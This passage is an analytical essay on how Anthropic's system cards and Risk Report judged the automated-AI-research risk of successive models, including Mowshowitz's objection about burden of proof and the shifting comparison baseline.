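Mowshowitz objected to how the company interpreted its evidence. He thought the right question was whether the results ruled out Mythos Preview being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and that they did not. (He wrote an extra "not" by mistake, which a reader pointed out.) The objection is about the burden of proof. To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs evidence that would look different if the model were above it. It isn't clear that 13 or 14 doubters out of 18 meet that standard, because nobody knows how many doubters there would be for a model that had crossed the threshold.

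Later system cards rely on comparisons with earlier models. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview in automated research. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, from July, says that model is no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating the work, but each new judgement then depends on the earlier one. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview, it was probably wrong about Opus 4.8 for the same reason.

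For the still later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic continued to rate the risk from automated AI research as low, and described the model as "well below" its human researchers and engineers. This sounds more confident than the "gray zone" of February, although the models had improved a great deal in between. But the comparison had changed from an entry-level researcher to the company's researchers in general, and a model could be well below the average researcher while matching a new recruit.

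The next full Risk Report came out in August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. It again assessed automated AI research, among other threats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of such reports. It had not done so for this one, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.
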